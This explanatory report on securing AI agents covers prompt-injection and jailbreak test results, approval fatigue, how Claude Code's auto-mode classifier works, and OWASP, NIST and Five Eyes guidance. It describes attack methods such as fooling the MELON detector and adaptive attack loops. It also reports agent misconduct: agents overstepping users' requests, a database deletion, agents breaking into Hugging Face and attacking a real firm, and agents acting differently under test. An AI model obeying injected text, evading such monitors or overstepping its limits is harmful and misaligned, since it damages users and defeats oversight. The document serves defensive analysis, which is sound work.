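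Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases across 29 attack scenarios, in which the agent acted without asking for approval. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them. After Anthropic added safeguards, 11.2% of the attacks still succeeded, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic also wanted a much lower rate before a wide release, and limited the pilot to 1,000 users.

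For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so an attacker who used all 100 attempts would have had a better chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote at the time that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk".

By 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and classifiers. The test had become too easy, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

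The results for Opus 4.5 are the most revealing, because Anthropic ran both tests on that model. In November 2025, the safeguards cut the attacks' success rate by more than four-fifths. On the stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that month cut it by only about a twentieth. Anthropic also changed how it ran the model and judged the results, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, a user in 2025 who took the 1.4% as a general measure of safety would have been badly misled.

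Even without safeguards, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 against the same stronger attacks, which is good evidence that the model itself had improved. With the probes and the action classifier, no attacks worked on Opus 5 and 0.3% worked on Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so these are no longer its latest results or models.

Other tests have also found attack success rates at or near zero. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for the extension running on Opus 4.8, in a test that combines known attack techniques. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Given what happened to Opus 4.5's figures, the important question is how these models would do against attacks designed for them.

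### Why a defence can pass a fixed test

A fixed test reuses attacks written before the defence existed. A developer can train a model to resist all of them and still know little about how it will handle a new one. A real attacker can reword a failed attack and try again, so the attacks that matter most are often missing from the test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers later used for CaMeL. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop attacks for this model, and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks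 also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the agent is doing.

Each attempt in those tests was a single run of a task with an attack planted in the data. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

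Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks work in a loop: a program proposes an attack, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. Most of the defences fell to more than 90% of these adaptive attacks. The 12 included defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but several were meant to stop prompt injection:

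- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The success rate went from as low as 1% on fixed attacks to over 95%. One winning attack presented the malicious steps as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's request.
- MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its success rate went from 2% to 96%.
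- Detectors screen text for attacks. Three of the four that the team tested let through more than 90%, and the fourth 71%.
- MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a request only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that the returned text contains an injection. An attacker who knew this added a note telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising. The second run then looked clean, and 95% of attacks succeeded.

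Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The results show that these defences can be broken, but not how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence score. A criminal who emails Dana gets much less feedback. The 96% for MetaSecAlign is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that one malicious email would work.

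The results also don't rule out better training. According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier research on image recognition found that training gave meaningful protection only when it included a continuing search for new attacks. OpenAI is attempting this for agents with its attacking model. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, so they object to weak tests of the layers rather than to the layers themselves.

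Some evidence suggests that fixing known weaknesses also helps against unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, of the classifier that checks a coding agent's actions in auto mode. Apollo showed Anthropic some attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is useful progress, but Apollo didn't design the second set to beat the improved classifier.

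### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan's competitions resemble real attacks more closely, because contestants can watch an agent respond and adjust their next attempt. In the first, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to manipulate the agent, from indirect attacks, which are planted in outside data. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Both rates are higher than the competition's 3.4% average because they measure success per user session rather than per attempt. The indirect rate is the relevant one for someone like Dana, who has no wish to attack the agent.

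Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor, which covered only indirect attacks. Each attempt was a single chat in which a contestant planted text and saw what the agent did. They counted 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. This is close to the 2025 average, but the scenarios, models and rules had all changed, so the similar rates don't show that agents had failed to improve.

A new rule made it harder for an attack to count as successful. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also leave it out of its final answer to the user. The 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 therefore excludes cases in which the agent took the action and then mentioned it. Those cases still matter, because telling Dana that the payroll file has been emailed to a stranger doesn't get it back. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action between 1% and 3% of the time.

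For every model, even the most resistant, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises how sharply the models differed, and suggests that such comparisons can help people choose one. The differences had little to do with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This supports the developers' case in one respect, since it suggests that how a company trains a model affects its resistance.

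After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against each model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants had developed attacks against the older model but never had the chance to attack the newer one, which may explain some of the improvement.

Another Gray Swan test shows how much persistence helps attackers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so persistence helped less than it would have in that case. Attackers were still about 13 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one.

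An agent's vulnerability also depends heavily on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. A company that quoted only the coding result would give a false impression of how the model behaves in a browser.

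Newer models also resist repeated attacks better. The Decoder reports that on one Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Willison (2026) found it surprising that nobody managed to extract the secret from Irarrázaval's email assistant, but wrote that the result matched a change he had noticed himself.

### 720 attacks without a success

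The most striking result in the developers' favour comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as they stood on July 17, 2026. Trajectory ran each of 72 scenarios, none of which Anthropic had seen, ten times. The attacks aimed at harm that would be hard to undo, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic reported in August that none of the 720 attempts had succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded.

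The figures imply 720 attempts on each model, since 5.83% of 720 is exactly 42 to the nearest whole attempt. Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the highest rate p that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0042

With 95% confidence, the success rate would then be below about 0.4% per attempt.

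But Trajectory ran only 72 different scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. In the extreme case, where all ten always agree, the test contains just 72 independent results. The same calculation then gives

(1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.041

or about 4%. The real limit probably lies between 0.4% and 4%. Combining the three Claude models wouldn't lower it much, because they all faced the same scenarios.

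Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models it tested, and attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The comparison with Codex may also favour Anthropic, because Anthropic may have trained its newer models on attacks similar to those that beat Opus 4.7, even though the scenarios were new to them.

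The test provides good evidence for trained resistance. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, the test could show very little about how much auto mode adds.

No independent group appears to have repeated the test, but other researchers have since broken the same kind of set-up. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on August 26. It worked on Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Two versions of a second attack worked in three of five runs and four of five runs. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. The AI Now Institute had published its Friendly Fire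 attack shortly before Trajectory's test, and its *Exploit Brief* lists Sonnet 5 in auto mode among the targets.

These results can all be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory measured how often a set of prepared attacks worked, whereas Rehberger searched for an attack that worked, as a criminal would, and then counted how often it succeeded. So although Trajectory's result of zero is fair for the attacks it tested, the risk to someone using Opus 5 in auto mode is not zero.

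An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe it, but asked for more independent confirmation. Models had become better at getting through firewalls when they thought a credible source had told them to, which made Willison more determined to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

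### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

A low attack success rate can be acceptable to a user and still useful to an attacker. Suppose a malicious email hijacks one in 1,000 agents that receive it. Dana might reasonably accept that risk in return for hours of saved work, particularly if the agent can't reach anything valuable. But an attacker who sends it to a million agents would hijack about 1,000 of them. This is partly why the developers can consider a rate good enough while Willison calls it a failing grade.

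Fast fixes reduce the damage by shortening the time an attacker can reuse a successful attack. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it sees criminals using into the same process that improved Atlas. But someone has to notice the attack first, and in thousands of cases from the 2026 competition, the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of the attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic also recommend precautions beyond trained resistance. OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task didn't require a login, to give it specific instructions, and to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

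## Should a person approve each action?

Anthropic advises people to review an agent's high-stakes changes, but early coding agents asked for approval for nearly everything. The version of Claude Code that Staufer and colleagues surveyed could read files in its starting folder freely but needed permission to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let software make many of these decisions, partly because people were approving almost every request.

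### Why early agents asked

Early agents made frequent mistakes, and a request for approval gave the user a chance to catch one before it did damage. For Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The agent was supposed to ask before buying shoes, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered trading shares too risky even with approval and barred it. On email sites, Operator also paused whenever the user stopped watching.

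Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model. Operator had to ask the user for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Even when Operator asked, the user could overlook an error such as a wrong recipient. Operator also relied on the model to decide when to ask, so a hijacked model might not ask at all. Claude Code's prompts are safer in this respect because the harness enforces them.

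Approval also keeps a person responsible, because a manager can ask Dana why the payroll file went out. Holding Dana responsible is fair only if the approval prompt made the problem reasonably easy to see.

The obvious drawback of requiring approval is that someone has to be there to give it. When Operator launched, Futurism complained that asking for confirmation "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user.

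### Approval fatigue

People who see frequent prompts learn to click yes without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some may prefer a different plan, but people also seem to read more closely when a prompt is rare and covers a decision they care about.

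Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

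Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but will run whatever code the script contains.

An approval prompt can also describe an action accurately without showing what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks suspicious.

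Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 24% when the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, the file's history and the combined effect of the steps, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At 50 prompts a day, that would be about 28 minutes instead of 14, so the more detailed prompt suits an agent that asks rarely.

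### YOLO mode and the normalization of deviance

Many users turn off permission prompts, which they call YOLO mode, for "you only live once". In Claude Code the setting is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, explains the appeal of YOLO mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. He left Claude Code to get a text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware. It took 40 minutes and needed only three more instructions from him, so he had breakfast while it worked. With prompts on, he would have had to approve something every few steps. He advised using YOLO mode only in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He also quoted Anthropic's documentation at the time, which recommended a container (a type of sandbox) without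 internet access.

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for a bad file edit, which can be undone, but not for an email that has already been sent.

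At the end of 2025, Willison admitted that he ran in YOLO mode all the time despite knowing the risks. He wrote "It hasn't burned me yet" and called this the problem.

He was drawing on an essay by Johann Rehberger on the website Embrace The Red. Rehberger borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had known for years about a faulty O-ring, a seal in the shuttle's rocket boosters, but so many launches succeeded that NASA stopped taking the risk seriously. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger's warning that companies are skipping human oversight of agents because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

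Uneventful use is some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence against rare disasters. After 1,000 independent sessions without harm, the risk in each could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), which would mean about 30 harmful sessions a month at a company that runs 10,000 a month. An attacker who finds a new injection could also raise the risk suddenly. But Rehberger's argument doesn't show how likely a disaster is, and some practices that have gone well so far really are safe.

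### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to YOLO mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans on August 14, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this to every plan. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI released for Codex in April.

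Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent decides to delete branches from the server that the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens next:

1. The harness checks whether the action needs review. Reading and searching files doesn't, and neither does editing files inside the project, since programmers can review those edits later. Deleting branches from a server does.
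2. The harness sends the action to a classifier, a second model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into approving, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an injection.
3. The classifier makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones.
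4. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4%. Here it should block the deletion, because the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
5. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

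Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier.

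### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks on every command would have raised the share blocked only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

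Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain why the rate was so low even early on. The setting may be part of the reason. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew that the study was evaluating them in some way, which could have made them more careful than usual.

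People did much better in another simulation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent for a simulated day. The 34 who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. But they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven described overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people judge a few clear questions.

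Yan also tested an automatic check that passed doubtful actions to a person. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved these actions 46% of the time. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some approvals of overreach by blocking the action and telling the agent to find another way.

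Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and customers get more from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have based that choice on how risky the work was.

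Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic itself wrote in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

### Reading a file, sending an email, deleting a database

Companies can use different methods for different actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It bans the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. Claude Code can also check actions with a classifier, after applying the user's "deny" and "ask" rules. The deny rules apply even in YOLO mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

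| | Reading a file | Sending an email | Deleting a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Produces too many prompts to review well | Works if the prompt shows the recipient, the text and the source of any attachment | Allows a careful person to stop it, but one careless click may be final |
| Automatic check | Adds little for ordinary files | Can compare the email with the user's request, but may miss a leak | Stops most wrongful deletions, but a single miss is very costly |
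| Reversibility | Leaves nothing to undo unless the contents get out | Requires a draft or a delay before sending | Requires a backup that the agent can't delete |
| Ban | Suits passwords and other secrets | Suits an agent that only summarises email | Suits almost any database in live use |

The best choice for ordinary files is to let the agent read them, and then to check what it tries to send out. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.

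Approval makes most sense for email. Dana sends far fewer emails than the number of files an agent reads, and knows who should receive the payroll file. The approval prompt would need to show where an attachment came from, or Dana could make the same mistake as the user with the auditor. An automatic check could handle routine replies to known contacts, so Dana sees only the unusual emails.

Agents should be banned from deleting live databases, and the databases should be backed up. Approval is too weak a safeguard for an action this destructive. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked it to. Lemkin recovered the Replit database with a rollback, but a backup wouldn't have helped if the agent had published the records. Anyone who needs to delete a database can do it themselves, as one person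 interviewed by Salerno and colleagues prefers to do with files.

Companies probably need to set such bans themselves. Yan let another 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about.

### What evidence would settle where a person is needed

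The most useful figure would be the share of an automatic check's misses that a person catches. In Anthropic's study, testers caught six of 116, but they had to answer prompts all session. A better trial would randomly assign people, in their real work, to auto mode alone or to auto mode plus a few well-explained prompts a week. An outside group would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, report results separately for emails, payments and deletions, and count how often each method blocked something the user wanted.

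If people caught half of the bad emails that auto mode missed, approval would be worth the interruption. If they still caught only about 5%, companies would do better to put the effort into sending delays, backups and bans. A trial like this would probably be too small to measure very rare disasters. To measure those, companies would have to publish how much harm occurred in each mode, the number of sessions and the kind of work involved.

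A company cannot use a trial to decide who should be responsible for the harm. It may want a person to approve payments so that someone is responsible for them, even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes. In that case, it should give that person few enough payments to check each one properly.

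## What security guidance asked for, and what companies did

Plenty of published advice covers which actions a company should ban its agents from taking and which it should leave to a person. Security organisations began issuing guidance on agents in February 2025, less than a month after OpenAI launched Operator, and governments followed in 2026. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary, and companies publish too little about their agents for outsiders to tell how closely they follow it.

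### OWASP's threat list and Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free security guidance. Many companies now use its "Top 10" lists of software risks as a baseline for their security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP published its first list of threats to agents on February 17, 2025, in *Agentic AI*.

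Torkura (2025), a security practitioner, counted 15 threats in that version. The December revision has 17, each with a description and suggested defences. The two highest-numbered entries cover attacks on protocols such as MCP and attacks through the supply chain. The revision still contains a paragraph saying that agents need no separate supply chain entry because an older list already covers the subject, so OWASP seems to have changed its mind. Between the two versions, attackers tampered with Amazon Q, Nx and postmark-mcp.

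The list also includes attacks that overwhelm an agent's human supervisors with requests. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and leaving high-risk ones to people. This is consistent with later evidence that people approve nearly every routine prompt.

In December 2025 the community condensed this work into a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The launch post, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, links some of the risks to known incidents:

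| Risk | What it means | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes the agent's goal | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials it shouldn't have | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a tool, model or add-on | GitHub MCP attack |
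| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT attack |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent saves false information and reuses it | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or alters messages | None |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
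| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Replit |

Four of the Top 10's entries have no named incident, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "these are not theoretical risks". EchoLeak and the attacks on GitHub's MCP server and AutoGPT were demonstrations by security companies, and the Amazon Q attack failed. The Replit incident is the clearest case of harm in ordinary use, but Lemkin got the data back. Most of the entries concern attacks, whereas most of the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues catalogued had no attacker. The Top 10 is therefore a better guide to what researchers have shown to be possible than to what a company is most likely to suffer.

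The last entry, rogue agents, is also muddled. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides hosted by the US standards institute NIST, defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" but uses Replit's agent as the example, which nobody had compromised. The slides also describe the production database it deleted as Replit's, although the database belonged to Lemkin's app. A company that uses the list to choose defences would need to separate hijacked agents from mistaken ones, because resistance to prompt injection does not stop an agent from running the wrong command on its own.

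The Top 10's main principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this principle limits autonomy, while least privilege limits agency. An agent that runs all night unsupervised, using a login that has few permissions, satisfies least privilege but may not satisfy least agency.

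Some of the recommended measures have held up better than others. Sotiropoulos advises strictly limiting tools, using sandboxes and locking outside components to specific versions, all of which work even if an attacker has fooled the model. The same list includes requiring approval for each action, but users of coding agents have shown that they stop reading the requests. It also includes sanitizing prompts, which adaptive attackers can often get around.

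Companies have adopted the list, at least in their documentation. Microsoft maps the ten risks to controls in Copilot Studio and Agent 365, its products for building and managing agents. The mapping helps customers find the right control, but it doesn't measure how many attacks that control stops.

### NIST and Singapore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a request for information about agent security on January 8, 2026, according to the security vendor Akto. In February CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched a broader programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols maintained by their users, and research on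 agents' security and identity. NIST promised to publish guidelines later.

Singapore moved faster, and on January 22 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agents. The framework recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deploying it, decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It is voluntary, but it states that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable so far. Rehberger had made much the same complaint about companies that skip oversight.

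NIST's most specific advice came in October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "AI", but its definition of an agent, a model with software that gives it tools, would fit most agents on sale. The practices cover preparation, detection, shutdown, recovery and public reporting.

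Two of the practices address mistakes that OpenAI made in the summer. The agencies advise companies to shut down undesired activity, and to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's staff had let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert, and when the company later restarted its tests, the agents soon had a new message board. Other practices include notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties.

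NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant "uninstructed" actions that break an operator's explicit or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, which excludes prompt injections. The Hugging Face break-in clearly counts as a control incident. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company had told Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional business, and the model attacked a real one with the same name. It probably counts, since attacking strangers breaks an implicit limit, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting such a case could argue that it had instructed the attack.

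On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and invited comments until December 18. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. NIST had therefore spent most of the year on groundwork, while agent products kept changing.

### The Five Eyes guide

The fullest government advice is the guide that the Australian Signals Directorate published on May 1, 2026, with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These countries share intelligence in an alliance called the Five Eyes. The guide is meant for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

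- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its keys and impersonates it.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor decisions at set-up. In one scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on old permission checks after an attacker has compromised its scheduling tool. The attacker reaches customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
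- Behaviour risks include loopholes, deception and obedience to malicious instructions. The agencies warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents. A small flaw can make a group of agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which the others accept as true.
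- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct a decision. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, their separate logs may not reveal which one made the mistake.

The categories overlap, as the guide's main scenario shows. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. It is filed under privilege, but the trouble also involves a bad tool, misplaced trust and misleading logs. The later chapters contain advice for each step:

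| What goes wrong | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finances, email and contracts | Give it the least access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends |
| The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it first deploys it | Check every request while the agent is running |
| Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces | Make agents authenticate each other, and keep their roles separate |
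| An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses | Allow only approved tools, and keep verifying their versions |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions |
| The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so nobody notices | Compare several independent monitoring systems |

The first recommendation would have helped most, because an agent that can't open the contracts can't change them for an attacker. Approval would have helped only if the reviewer noticed something odd about a payment that a trusted agent had prepared.

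The agencies say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's permission. Many early products did not work this way. OpenAI's Operator, for example, left that judgement to the model. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider who had an agent delete the firewall logs.

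The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list dozens of practices without ranking them by cost or effectiveness, so a small company gets little help deciding where to start. At least one practice may not have been feasible. The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Five months earlier, OWASP had written that such mechanisms "do not yet exist" for language models and had recommended controlled hosting and regular testing instead.

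In the guide, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

This advice, taken literally, would rule out much of what companies sell agents for. Dana's assistant reads confidential email, coding agents change software that businesses depend on, and OpenAI's own legal and finance staff use Codex. The guide also devotes many pages to controls for high-impact actions, which an organisation following the advice strictly would seldom need. The advice makes more sense as a starting point, since the guide's conclusion recommends deploying agents gradually, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks,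 and other chapters describe how to extend their access as evidence accumulates.

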